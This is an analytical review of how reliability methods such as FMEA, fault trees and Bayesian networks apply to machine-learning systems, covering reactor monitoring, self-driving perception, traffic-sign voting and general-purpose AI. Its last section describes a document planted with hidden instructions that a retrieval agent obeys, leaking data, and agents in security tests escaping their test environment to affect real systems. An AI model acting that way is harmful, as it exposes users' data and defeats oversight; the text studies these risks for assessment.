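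K decreases exponentially with distance. How fast it decreases depends on an "interpolation length" that engineers choose for each variable. To see the effect, take a new case and three training examples with the same coolant flow and the same coolant temperature. Their fuel temperatures differ from the prediction by 2, 4 and 5 °C:

| Difference from the prediction | K with a length of 20 °C | K with a length of 5 °C |
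|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4 °C | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 5 °C | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| **Average (r)** | **0.57: accept** | **0.13: reject** |

The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated accidents, or transients, in which one pump slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. They then tested it on three sets of 255 new transients: one similar to the training data, one that included hotter fuel, and one with colder fuel. Each transient lasts 200 seconds and contains 2,000 predictions. A prediction counts as correct if it is within ±10 °C of the simulated temperature. These are the results with the longer interpolation lengths (20 °C for temperatures and 20 kg per second for the flow):

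| Test set | Predictions that were correct | Correct predictions that DARE rejected | Wrong predictions that DARE accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 84% | 10.8% | None |
| Hotter | 79% | 59.9% | None |
| Colder | 76% | 46.0% | None |

For the hotter set, the INL report gives 68.4% instead of 59.9%. According to its own counts, 68.4% is the share of all predictions, including wrong ones, that DARE rejected.

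In one of the hotter single transients that the report examines, DARE rejected 92.3% of the correct predictions, compared with 9.8% in a transient similar to the training data. With the shorter lengths of 5 °C and 5 kg per second, it rejected 98.0% in the hotter transient and 31.5% in the similar one. The report gives the share of correct predictions accepted in the similar transient with the shorter lengths as 78.9%, but the right figure is 68.5%, which also agrees with the other scores in its table.

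DARE therefore discards most of the network's correct predictions in the hotter transients, when the failing pump loses more speed and operators most need a prediction. Shorthill and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can tell whether a correct prediction was a coincidence if the training data don't support it. They also say that DARE would be unsuitable for networks that learn the underlying physics and can predict reliably outside their training data.

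DARE accepted about 755,000 predictions in the three sets, and none was wrong. The 2,000 predictions in a transient are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than 755,000 independent predictions would be. If each transient counts as one trial, there were 765 trials without a failure, and the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues then supports only the claim that DARE accepts a wrong prediction in fewer than about 0.4% of such transients. The result also depends on the interpolation lengths. With the lengths that worked best on the training data, DARE accepted about 500 wrong predictions in the similar set.

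### Whether DARE's score is a probability

Shorthill and colleagues' test results contradict their description of r as the probability that the network succeeds on a particular input. If that description were right, an analyst could use 1 − r as the probability of a basic event in a fault tree. Fewer than half of the predictions with a score below 0.5 should then be correct, but in the hotter set, 240,333 of the 348,923 rejected predictions (69%) were correct. The accepted predictions should have included some errors, since a score of 0.6 would mean a 40% chance of being wrong, but there were none. The score also changes with the interpolation length, although the network stays the same.

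Shorthill and colleagues tried to derive a reliability from the score in two ways. First, they treated 1 − r as the rate of failure per prediction. With an average score of 0.95, the chance of getting through u predictions without an error would be e^(−0.05u), which is only 37% after 20 predictions, and this network makes 20 predictions in two seconds. They consider this formula too pessimistic and unstable, and they point out that software does not deteriorate with use. Second, they took the average score itself, 0.95, as the reliability. They acknowledge that this may be incomplete and instead recommend using DARE to check individual predictions in operation.

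So DARE's score can't serve as a PRA probability in its present form. Engineers could calibrate it by grouping test predictions by score and measuring the error rate in each group. Those rates would be probabilities, but only for the mix of transients in the test.

An analyst can also ignore the score and put DARE's decisions into an event tree. The counts from the tests give these branches:

| Branch | Similar | Hotter | Colder |
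|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction accepted | 75.2% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Wrong prediction accepted | None seen | None seen | None seen |
| Prediction rejected, backup needed | 24.8% | 68.4% | 58.8% |

For the second branch, the analyst should enter a distribution with an upper limit instead of entering zero. The third branch depends on the backup method, which INL did not test. If the backup gave a wrong temperature one time in a hundred, about 0.25% of the temperatures in the similar transients would be wrong, and about 0.7% in the hotter ones. The analyst would also need to know how often each type of transient occurs, because the researchers simulated an equal number of each (255).

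The backup may not be independent either. In another test, the sensor above the core drifted upwards by 0.1 °C per second during a transient. DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, along with 376 of the 691 correct ones. But if the backup used the same sensor, it would also receive the wrong temperature.

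## Automated driving: fault trees, Bayesian networks and updating in use

The warehouse team gave dust its own branch in the event tree. A self-driving car encounters many such conditions, including fog, low sun and parked vans that hide pedestrians, and a branch for every combination would soon make the tree unmanageable. Some engineers therefore convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. In the network, fog is one variable that can affect several sensors, and the car can update the probabilities while it drives.

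Three studies from 2025 each supply part of an analysis that combines FMEA and PRA. The first converts a fault tree for collisions into a Bayesian network but has no FMEA. The second uses an FMEA to weight the votes of three image models but has no PRA. The third updates a Bayesian network during operation.

### From gates to conditional probabilities

The conversion follows fixed rules. Each event in the tree becomes a variable with two values, "yes" and "no", and arrows run from the inputs of a gate to its output. Basic events keep their probabilities. Each gate becomes a table with the probability of the output for every combination of inputs:

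| Input A occurs | Input B occurs | Probability of output, AND gate | Probability of output, OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The software calculates the probability of the output by multiplying each entry by the probability of its combination of inputs and adding up the results. For the baler's two detectors, only the last row of the AND column contributes to the sum, which gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This matches the fault tree, because converting a tree to a network never changes the answer by itself.

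The advantage is that a network also works backwards, from an observed failure to its likely causes, using Bayes' theorem:

P(cause | failure) = P(failure | cause) × P(cause) / P(failure)

Suppose the baler's belt has failed to stop automatically, which happens with probability 0.0015. A stuck relay has a probability of 0.001 and always causes this failure, so the probability that the relay was stuck is now 1 × 0.001 / 0.0015, or about 67%. The probability that the camera's detector missed the person rises from 1% to about 34%.

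Analysts can also replace the zeros and ones with probabilities in between. A car that fails to notice a pedestrian may still miss them by a metre, so the entry for a collision could be 0.1 instead of 1. They can add arrows that the tree lacked, such as one from fog to the camera and another from fog to the lidar. The beta-factor model combines all shared causes into a single number, whereas a network can have a separate variable for each cause the analysts know about.

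### A collision budget of 100 FIT

Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, apply the conversion to a fault tree for collisions of a self-driving car. The tree has 29 basic events, from a failed camera to a cyberattack. Failure rates are in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Dai and Kantarci allow the whole car 100 FIT, which over 10,000 hours of operation gives a collision probability of

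100 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000 = 0.001.

In this tree, 18 of the basic events are each enough to cause a collision. The other 11 matter only in combination and add almost nothing to the total. Adding up the published rates of the 18 events gives the whole budget:

| Part of the system | Events | Total (FIT) | Average per event (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 46.06 | 5.8 |
| External factors | 4 | 18.93 | 4.7 |
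| Decision-making | 3 | 18.85 | 6.3 |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.16 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **100.00** | **5.6** |

Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception contributes most to the risk of a collision, but nobody measured the failure rates behind this conclusion. They "randomly assign failure rates to basic events" so that the total stays within the budget. Perception gets 46% of the budget mainly because it has 8 of the 18 events, or 44%. Three of those eight concern the car's estimate of its own position. If the analysts had merged the three into one, perception would have had 6 of 16 events, and random rates would have given it about 38% of the budget. Decision-making has the highest failure rate per event.

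The article also reports that the fault tree and the network give the same collision probability, 0.001. This agreement shows only that the conversion worked, although the article presents it as confirmation that both are accurate.

The tree's structure is also flawed. An AND gate joins the camera, lidar, radar, GPS receiver and motion sensor, so a car with only GPS working counts as safe. With the published rates, the probability that all five fail within 10,000 hours is about 10⁻²¹. Dai and Kantarci mention environmental interference as a cause of sensor failure, but weather is a separate basic event in the tree, and a direct conversion to a Bayesian network leaves it independent of the sensors. The warehouse team's first tree contained the same mistake, which a Bayesian network is well suited to correcting.

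### What public records suggest

Realistic failure rates are hard to find. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, checked the numbers in an earlier fault tree for self-driving cars. The radar's failure probability came from a 1954 publication, and the values for the camera and lidar were described as arbitrary in their source.

They therefore turned to the disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars file in California. A disengagement occurs when the test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Between December 2020 and November 2021, problems with object detection led to 708 disengagements, which Richter and colleagues estimate as about 0.002 per hour, or 2.15 million FIT. The three matching events in Dai and Kantarci's tree (a missed object, a false detection and a misclassification) total 19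 FIT, about 110,000 times less.

Many of these disengagements would have ended harmlessly without the driver's intervention, but that matters less to the comparison because the basic event in the tree is a detection failure, not a collision. The test drivers initiated 645 of the 708 disengagements and the systems only 63, which suggests that the systems rarely flagged their own detection problems. Perception as a whole accounts for 47% of all the disengagements, very close to Dai and Kantarci's 46%, but the match is a coincidence because their rates were randomly assigned.

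Even with data, it is easy to miscalculate an hourly failure rate. Richter and colleagues cite a pedestrian detector that combines lidar and camera and was correct in 99.16% of 8,000 frames, recorded over 267 seconds. They convert this to 0.11 failures per hour, which treats 99.16% as the chance of getting through all 267 seconds without an error. But 0.84% of 8,000 frames is 67 wrong frames in under five minutes, or about 900 an hour. Many of those would be successive frames of the same person, so the hourly rate of separate failures lies between these two figures.

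### Whether a hardware limit fits a misclassification

The limit of 100 FIT (failures per billion hours) comes from the ISO 26262 standard, which assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could prevent it. Dai and Kantarci assume level B. Their limit is ten times as high as the ten failures per billion hours mentioned at the Torc event.

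The standard sets this limit for random hardware failures, and Dai and Kantarci acknowledge that they extend it to software only "notionally". For misclassification, their tree allows 6.56 FIT, or one misclassification in about 150 million hours. By the zero-failure testing formula, a team would need to drive about 460 million hours without a misclassification to support that claim with 95% confidence. No image model comes near such a rate, and none needs to, because most misclassifications do no harm. For example, it rarely matters if a model mistakes a van for a lorry.

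The number makes more sense as a limit on collisions that result from misclassification. Suppose one misclassification in a million leads to a collision. The team could then enter 0.000001 in the conditional probability table instead of 1, and the limit would allow the model 6.56 misclassifications in 1,000 hours. Nobody has measured this probability either, but it is the right quantity to look for. The team could estimate it with an event tree that follows a misclassification through the remaining safeguards.

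### Faults and performance limits

The hardware limit also fits badly because harm can occur without a broken part or programming mistake. In one of the first fatal accidents with automated driving, a Tesla's perception system mistook a white trailer for part of the sky. Like the dust in the warehouse, this kind of harm falls mainly under ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality".

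| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Hardware or software fault | Performance limit without a fault, or foreseeable misuse |
| Example | Wheel-speed sensor fails while the car brakes | Working camera can't see lane markings under snow |
| Typical remedy | Self-tests, redundancy, fallback braking | More training data, another type of sensor, no automated driving in snow |
| Numerical limits | Yes, for random hardware failures | None |

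Analysts who apply ISO 21448 look for a "functional insufficiency", which is a weakness of the system, and a "triggering condition", which is a situation that exposes the weakness and leads to harm. For example, a detector's poor performance on snowy pictures is a functional insufficiency, and snow is its triggering condition. Foreseeable misuse includes a driver relying too heavily on an assistance system and no longer watching the road. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that neither standard explicitly mentions neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers them directly, and Torc's FMEA of the machine-learning pipeline could supply evidence for it.

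The car itself makes no such distinction, since a pedestrian is in equal danger whether the camera is broken or blinded by fog. A Bayesian network can hold both causes in one table. In an invented example, a camera has a fault with probability 0.0001, and there is fog in 2% of encounters with a pedestrian:

| Camera | Fog | Probability of missing the pedestrian | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
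| Working | No | 0.01 | 62% |
| Working | Yes | 0.30 | 38% |
| Faulty | Either | 1 | 0.6% |

The overall probability of a miss is about 0.016. An analysis limited to faults would have included only the last row and given a probability of 0.0001. The network also helps after an accident. If a self-test shows that the camera was working, the last row is ruled out and the probability that there was fog rises slightly.

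### Weather and occlusion

Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, builds a larger model of this type in a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa. The top event is a failure of object detection, and the tree has three branches:

| Branch | Basic events | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering conditions | Weather; occlusion (something hides the object) | ISO 21448 |
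| Functional insufficiencies | Unfamiliar objects; rare driving situations; badly synchronised sensors; weak sensor fusion | ISO 21448 |
| Failure modes | Missed object; false detection; camera error together with lidar error | Mainly ISO 26262 |

In the network, weather has four values (sunny, cloudy, rainy and foggy) and so does occlusion, from fully visible to unknown. Dai adds arrows from both to "missed object", which a fault tree with independent basic events could not represent. The probabilities come partly from running the PointPillars object detector on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and partly from the literature and expert judgement.

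Dai then sets the top event to "yes" and lets the network work backwards:

| Event | Probability before | Probability given a detection failure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.5% | 58.7% |
| Adverse weather | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Weak sensor fusion | 18.0% | 23.9% |
| Missed object | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| False detection | 6.1% | 7.9% |

The thesis describes weather and occlusion as the most significant contributors, which "contributes to 45.76% and 58.72%, respectively". These figures are the probabilities that each condition was present when detection failed. They don't divide the failures between causes, and the two already add up to more than 100%. Occlusion was present in 59% of failures, but it was also present about half the time overall.

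Comparing the two columns gives a better measure of the effect. By Bayes' theorem, detection is about 1.45 times as likely to fail with occlusion as without it, and about 1.39 times as likely in adverse weather as in good weather. If adverse weather occurred only 5% of the time but had the same effect on detection, the figure in the last column would be 6.8% instead of 45.8%, and weather would come last in the table instead of second.

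The assumed frequency of bad weather is therefore crucial, but questionable. Dai specifies the detector for daytime driving in clear weather, yet assumes a 38% probability of adverse weather. The fault tree also treats occlusion as sufficient to cause a failure. Since occlusion is present half the time, the tree taken literally implies that detection fails at least half the time. The Bayesian network can correct this with a conditional probability table in which occlusion only makes failure more likely.

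Dai acknowledges that the tables rest mainly on expert assumptions or hypothetical rates and proposes to refine them with data from real driving. The thesis shows that one network can represent both standards' causes of harm, but its numbers would not yet be suitable for a PRA.

### Ranking misread traffic signs by danger

Dai and Kantarci's tree counts every misclassification as a collision, regardless of what the car mistakes for what. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, use an FMEA to distinguish between different misclassifications. Their worksheet for a traffic-sign recogniser lists eight failure modes, including a wrong answer, no answer, a late answer and a blocked camera, but the analysis concentrates on wrong answers.

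They rated every possible confusion between two signs. With the 43 types of sign in their German dataset, that makes 1,806 ratings:

| Severity level | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No danger | Pedestrian crossing read as school crossing | 0 |
| 1 | Minor effect, accident unlikely | Speed limit 60 read as a general danger sign | 1 |
| 2 | Possible serious accident | Speed limit 30 read as 80 | 10 |

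A model's risk score is its average severity score per image. For example, the oldest of the three models, AlexNet, made 45 serious and 155 minor errors on 6,315 test images, so its risk score is

(45 × 10 + 155 × 1) / 6,315 ≈ 0.096.

This resembles a risk priority number without the detection rating, which Gao and colleagues leave out because the system works in real time. It is better founded than most such numbers because the likelihood of each error comes from tests, though the scores of 0, 1 and 10 are still a matter of judgement.

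The system runs the models AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on each image. Gao and colleagues used half of the test images to calculate a risk score for each model, then gave each model a weight inversely proportional to its score. The weights were 0.13 for AlexNet, 0.30 for VGG16 and 0.57 for EfficientNetB0. They used the other half of the images to test several voting methods.

In "hard" voting, each model outputs one sign. EfficientNetB0 has 0.57 of the total weight, so its choice always wins a weighted hard vote and the other two models never affect the result. In "soft" voting, each model spreads its confidence over all the signs, and the system adds up the weighted confidences. Suppose EfficientNetB0 assigns 55% to "30" and 45% to "80", while the other two models each assign 90% to "80". The total for "80" is then 0.57 × 0.45 + 0.43 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64, so the system chooses "80" even though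 EfficientNetB0 favours "30".

| System | Correct | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Soft vote, weights from the FMEA | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |
| Soft vote, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 |

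The FMEA weights give the fewest serious and minor errors, although the weights suggested by the language model GPT-4o give slightly more correct answers. Serious errors are few enough for chance to affect the comparison. When Gao and colleagues divided the test images differently for a second experiment, the FMEA-weighted vote made 14 serious errors and EfficientNetB0 alone made 16. Compared with equal weights, the FMEA weights reduced minor errors more consistently, from 47 to 24 in the first experiment and from 52 to 28 in the second.

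### What the FMEA changed in the design

The FMEA affected the design only through the three weights. It didn't lead to a new sensor, different training or a lower speed when the models' outputs differ. Its severity ratings hardly affected the weights. If Gao and colleagues had ignored severity and made each weight inversely proportional to the model's error rate, the weights would have been 0.14, 0.33 and 0.53 instead of 0.13, 0.30 and 0.57. The models that made the most errors also made the most dangerous ones, so most of the benefit probably came from giving more weight to the more accurate models.

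Severity might matter more if each model had a separate weight for each type of sign. A model that often confuses speed limits but never misses a stop sign could then have a low weight for speed limits and a high weight for stop signs.

Some of the ratings also look wrong. In the German dataset, misreading a stop sign as a general danger sign or as "go right" has severity 0, although a car that makes this mistake might drive into a junction without stopping. In a second dataset, which contains Arabic signs, misreading a stop sign as "front or right" has severity 1. A different team could easily have ranked these errors differently.

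The models' errors were also far from independent. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least two models are wrong. With independent errors, that would happen for about 0.3% of the images, but the majority vote was wrong for 2.1%, about seven times as many. All three models learned from the same training images and received the same test images. A dirty lens would affect all of them, and a better voting rule couldn't recover information missing from the image.

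Gao and colleagues also tested the system on images they had altered slightly to fool the models. In one of the stronger attacks, EfficientNetB0 alone made 118 serious errors and the FMEA-weighted vote made 48. The majority vote made 338, partly because it used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest model, whenever all three models disagreed. But even the weighted vote classified only 62% of the signs correctly, far too few for use in a car.

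An analyst could use the measured error rates in a fault tree. Eleven serious errors in 6,315 images give a probability of 0.0017 per image, which is much better founded than a randomly assigned FIT value. The analyst would still need to know how many signs the car meets, how many images it takes of each, and how often a serious misreading ends in a collision. Deliberate attacks have no natural frequency, so Pavlitska and colleagues follow a car-industry cybersecurity standard and rate how feasible each attack is and how much damage it could do.

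### A test for unfamiliar images

The voting system uses the same weights in sunshine and fog. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) adjusts how much the car relies on its sign recogniser for each image. Its example is a platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow one driven by a human. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and a statistical method called SafeML checks whether each image resembles the training data.

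DARE, the method for the reactor's temperature network, compares each case with its nearest training examples. SafeML compares whole distributions. If the network reads a sign as "60", SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images for "60". It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one distribution must shift to turn it into the other. Take four brightness values from each, in order:

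| Training images | New image | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 160 | 50 | 110 |
| | **Average** | **65** |

The new image is darker, and its distance from the training data is 65. To judge whether that is unusually large, SafeML draws many random samples and measures their distances too. The p-value is the share of those distances that are at least as large as the new image's. If 4 of 1,000 samples have a distance of at least 65, the p-value is 0.004.

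SafeML repeats this for red, green and blue. By the paper's formula, it flags an image as unreliable if the p-value for any one colour is 0.01 or less. (One sentence in the paper requires all three colours, but the next contradicts it.)

The paper shows detailed results for two misread signs, and SafeML flagged both, with p-values of 0.0000 for every colour. One of the images was dark and partly hidden, and the test can detect darkness because it changes the distribution of pixel values. The test can't detect shapes, because rearranging the pixels doesn't change the distribution. A clear picture of a "30" sign that the network reads as "80" might easily pass, because the two signs have nearly the same colours.

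The test may also flag too many images. A single photograph has one kind of lighting, whereas the training images for a sign cover many, so even an ordinary photograph can differ significantly from those images as a group.

### How a flag changes the vehicle's behaviour

The Bayesian network combines SafeML's result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensor readings. It calculates probabilities for six states, from S0 (fully safe) to S5 (critical failure of the learned component), and each state has a recommended action. In S3 the vehicle slows down, and in S4 it may brake hard. In S5 it stops relying on the sign recogniser and falls back on a basic form of adaptive cruise control.

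The simulations kept distance and sensor quality constant and within safe limits. That left two inputs, the flag and whether the vehicle was within the speed limit it had read, so all the published results come down to four cases:

| Image flagged | Within the limit it read | S0: fully safe | S3: elevated risk | S4: high risk | S5: critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 42.5% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
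| No | No | 10.2% | 31.8% | 24.6% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.4% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 54.1% |
| Yes | No | 3.0% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 42.5% |

(S1 and S2, which call for caution, make up the rest.)

A SafeML flag makes S5 the most likely state even if everything else looks normal, so the vehicle switches to the fallback. Without SafeML, a vehicle that misread a low limit as a high one would stay in the first row and keep driving. Arshadizadeh and colleagues rightly count this protection as the main benefit.

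The percentages are hard to interpret as probabilities. In the first row nothing is wrong, yet the three most dangerous states have a combined probability of 32%. If that were true, the platoon would be in danger for about a third of an ordinary journey. Among flagged images, exceeding the speed limit lowers the combined probability of these states from 88% to 83%, so speeding seems to make the vehicle slightly safer. The network's numbers work more like scores for choosing an action, so an analyst shouldn't copy them into a PRA.

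To estimate the risk properly, the team would need to know how often SafeML flags misread signs and how often it flags correctly read ones. Suppose the network misreads 2% of signs, and SafeML flags 90% of those but also 10% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged sign is misread is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%.

Without a flag, the probability of a misreading is about 0.2%. If SafeML instead flagged half of the correctly read signs, a flag would raise it from 2% to only 3.5%.

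Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not report either rate. They concentrated on misread images, and in their table of ten cases, two of the eight flagged signs were read correctly. They consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe, but frequent fallbacks give the operator a reason to switch SafeML off, as with the baler's camera. They also mention occasional misses, but both unflagged signs in the table were read correctly. The simulations produced probabilities of states, not counts of collisions, so they don't show how much safer the platoon would be.

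"Updating in use" here applies only to the estimate for the sign that the vehicle has just passed. A flag changes that estimate but not the network's conditional probability tables, so if an expert guessed a table wrongly, it stays wrong however many signs the vehicle passes. To correct it, the operator would have to record how often flagged and unflagged signs turned out to be misread. The vehicle can't collect this information because it doesn't know what the signs really showed, so somebody would have to label a sample of the images or compare them with a map of speed limits.

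## General-purpose AI: risk assessment without a fixed system

The platoon's sign recogniser has one task, and every picture it receives has one right answer. A general-purpose language model might translate a contract for one user and write software for the next. If developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, it becomes an agent, which chooses its own steps to complete a task. Such a system lacks the usual starting points of a safety analysis. An FMEA requires a list of parts and what each should do, and Pai's definition of failure probability requires an operational profile. Users can quickly change that profile by finding a new use for the model, and the developer can replace the model without changing its name.

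One group of researchers has adapted PRA to such systems and another has adapted FMEA, but neither has combined the two.

### Starting from capabilities instead of parts

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid. Their framework, PRA for AI, starts instead from about 60 "aspects" of a system in four categories:

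| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Deductive reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Software engineering, life sciences |
| Affordances | Access and surroundings that let it act | Available tools, access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | Privacy, infrastructure, ecosystems |

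In "bottleneck analysis", assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. This partly makes up for the lack of a fixed system, because they consider an upgrade or an extra tool before anyone adds it.

Assessors also look for two types of hazard. In an incompetence-based hazard, the system tries to do something useful and fails, which an FMEA would cover too. In a competence-based hazard, the system succeeds at something harmful, such as devising an effective new scam. Nothing has failed, so an ordinary FMEA would probably miss it, as it missed the fire exit at the warehouse. Finally, assessors look for dangerous combinations. Strong reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that none of them would allow alone.

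The framework also requires assessors to record which model versions they are assessing, over what period, and with which tools and safeguards. A major update should trigger a new assessment.

### A planted document, followed to the leak

Assessors then trace how an aspect could lead to harm, step by step. They can work forwards from a capability, as in an event tree, or backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the six elements of such a "risk pathway" with an agent that looks up information in a collection of documents:

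| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can add outside documents to its collection |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | The agent retrieves it during a routine query and follows the instructions |
| Hazard near the harm | The agent forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
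| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security suffer |

For the propagation step, the framework lists mechanisms by which harm can spread or grow. "Accrual", for example, covers events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. "Correlation" covers harm from many copies of a system making the same decision.

To estimate the likelihood, assessors multiply conditional probabilities along the pathway, just as in an event tree. The published example has no numbers, so suppose that the assessors consider one year and choose these: 0.2 that somebody plants a document, 0.5 that the agent retrieves it, 0.3 that the agent then obeys it, and 0.5 that the data gets past the company's other defences. The result is

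0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015.

### Severity and likelihood bands

The assessors don't enter 0.015 in the final table. They convert it to one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten. Level 8 runs from certainty to 1 in 10, level 7 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on down to level 1. Harm has six levels, with criteria that include these:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
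|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

(The $40 billion is probably a slip for $400 billion, because levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate a death with $10 million.)

Broad bands suit rough estimates, but these bands contain mistakes. Likelihood level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so an event with a probability of 1 in a billion has no level. Some of the everyday comparisons are also wrong. The table lists throwing two sixes three times in a row as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but the probability is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who calibrated against that comparison could overestimate a risk by a factor of 50 or more.

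A second table combines the severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the leaked data would cost $20 million, the severity is 1, the likelihood is 7 and the risk level is 4. The same loss would also get a 4 if its probability were 90%, which is 60 times as high. Like risk priority numbers, the risk levels only rank risks.

### The report card

The framework's spreadsheet workbook collects the risk levels in a report card. For each group of aspects, the card shows the highest level of any scenario, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe risk. The card can also sort the scenarios by the type of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or a breakdown of government. A separate log records the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each estimate.

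Taking the highest level also hides an accumulation of smaller risks. Suppose a system has 50 independent scenarios of severity 3, each with a probability of 0.5%. Each gets risk level 5, so the group does too. But the probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, which would be level 7. In a classical PRA, the analyst would add up the scenarios.

There are other differences:

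| | Classical PRA | PRA for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical initiating event | A pump or pipe fails | A user gets round the safeguards; retraining changes the model's behaviour |
| End of the analysis | Core damage, or the release and its consequences | Harm to individuals, society or the biosphere |
| Source of probabilities | Failure records and tests where they exist, otherwise judgement | Tests where they exist, but mostly judgement |
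| Expression of uncertainty | A probability distribution | A band and a written explanation |
| When assessors disagree | A wider distribution | Discussion, then the highest estimate |

The initiating events for AI come from the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment maintains.

Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to use data. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor can cite that figure as partial evidence for one step of a pathway. But no comparable test exists for how a leak affects public trust, and for steps like that they expect structured expert judgement. They acknowledge that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and are hard to validate.

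Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework and liked how it breaks scenarios down, but they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. The paper only announces case studies, and no completed assessment appears to have been published. So there is no evidence yet that the list of aspects helps assessors find hazards they would otherwise miss.

### An FMEA for models, tools and agents

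*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the FMEA but widens its scope from the model to everything around it. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part may seem to work when examined alone.

AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels. At level 1, a technical component fails, for instance when a model cites a source that doesn't exist. At level 2, an agent's working loop fails because it relies on outdated information, skips a check or doesn't stop. At level 3, the agent does something it isn't authorized to do. At level 4, the fault lies in how several agents work together or how people oversee them. One incident can involve all four levels. In recent cybersecurity tests, agents found a way out of their test environment (level 1), continued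 past its boundary (level 2) and affected real systems (level 3), and oversight of the tests was too weak (level 4).

The worksheet has 12 failure modes, including these:

| Origin | Failure mode | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs drift away from the training data | More errors on standard test cases | Monitoring and retesting |
| Model | Unsupported statement | Missing or contradictory sources | Check sources before using the answer |
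| Tool | Timeout or changed interface | Sudden rise in tool errors | Automatic cut-off |
| Agent | Unsafe action | Action goes beyond the task | Minimal permissions and a separate check of each action |
| Several agents | Information lost in handovers | Critical facts missing from summaries | Fewer handovers, with the original text attached |

People appear in the analysis mainly as a reason other failures go unnoticed, for example because staff trust the system too much or don't know whom to alert. No row covers a supervisor who approves an agent's actions without reading them.

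Pan and colleagues also count a right answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning, and a refusal as a success if the model lacked the information to answer. An analyst should be careful about copying this scoring into a fault tree. Unsound reasoning is a warning that the next answer may be wrong, but it belongs in the tree only when it contributes to the top event. Pan and colleagues also point out that the reasoning a model writes out may differ from what produced its answer.

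The worksheet has columns for causes, warning signs and controls but none for effects, severity or occurrence, so a team can use it as a checklist but not to rank the failures. Pan and colleagues don't test it. Their three case studies concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated errors in a car's perception system, and none involves a language model.

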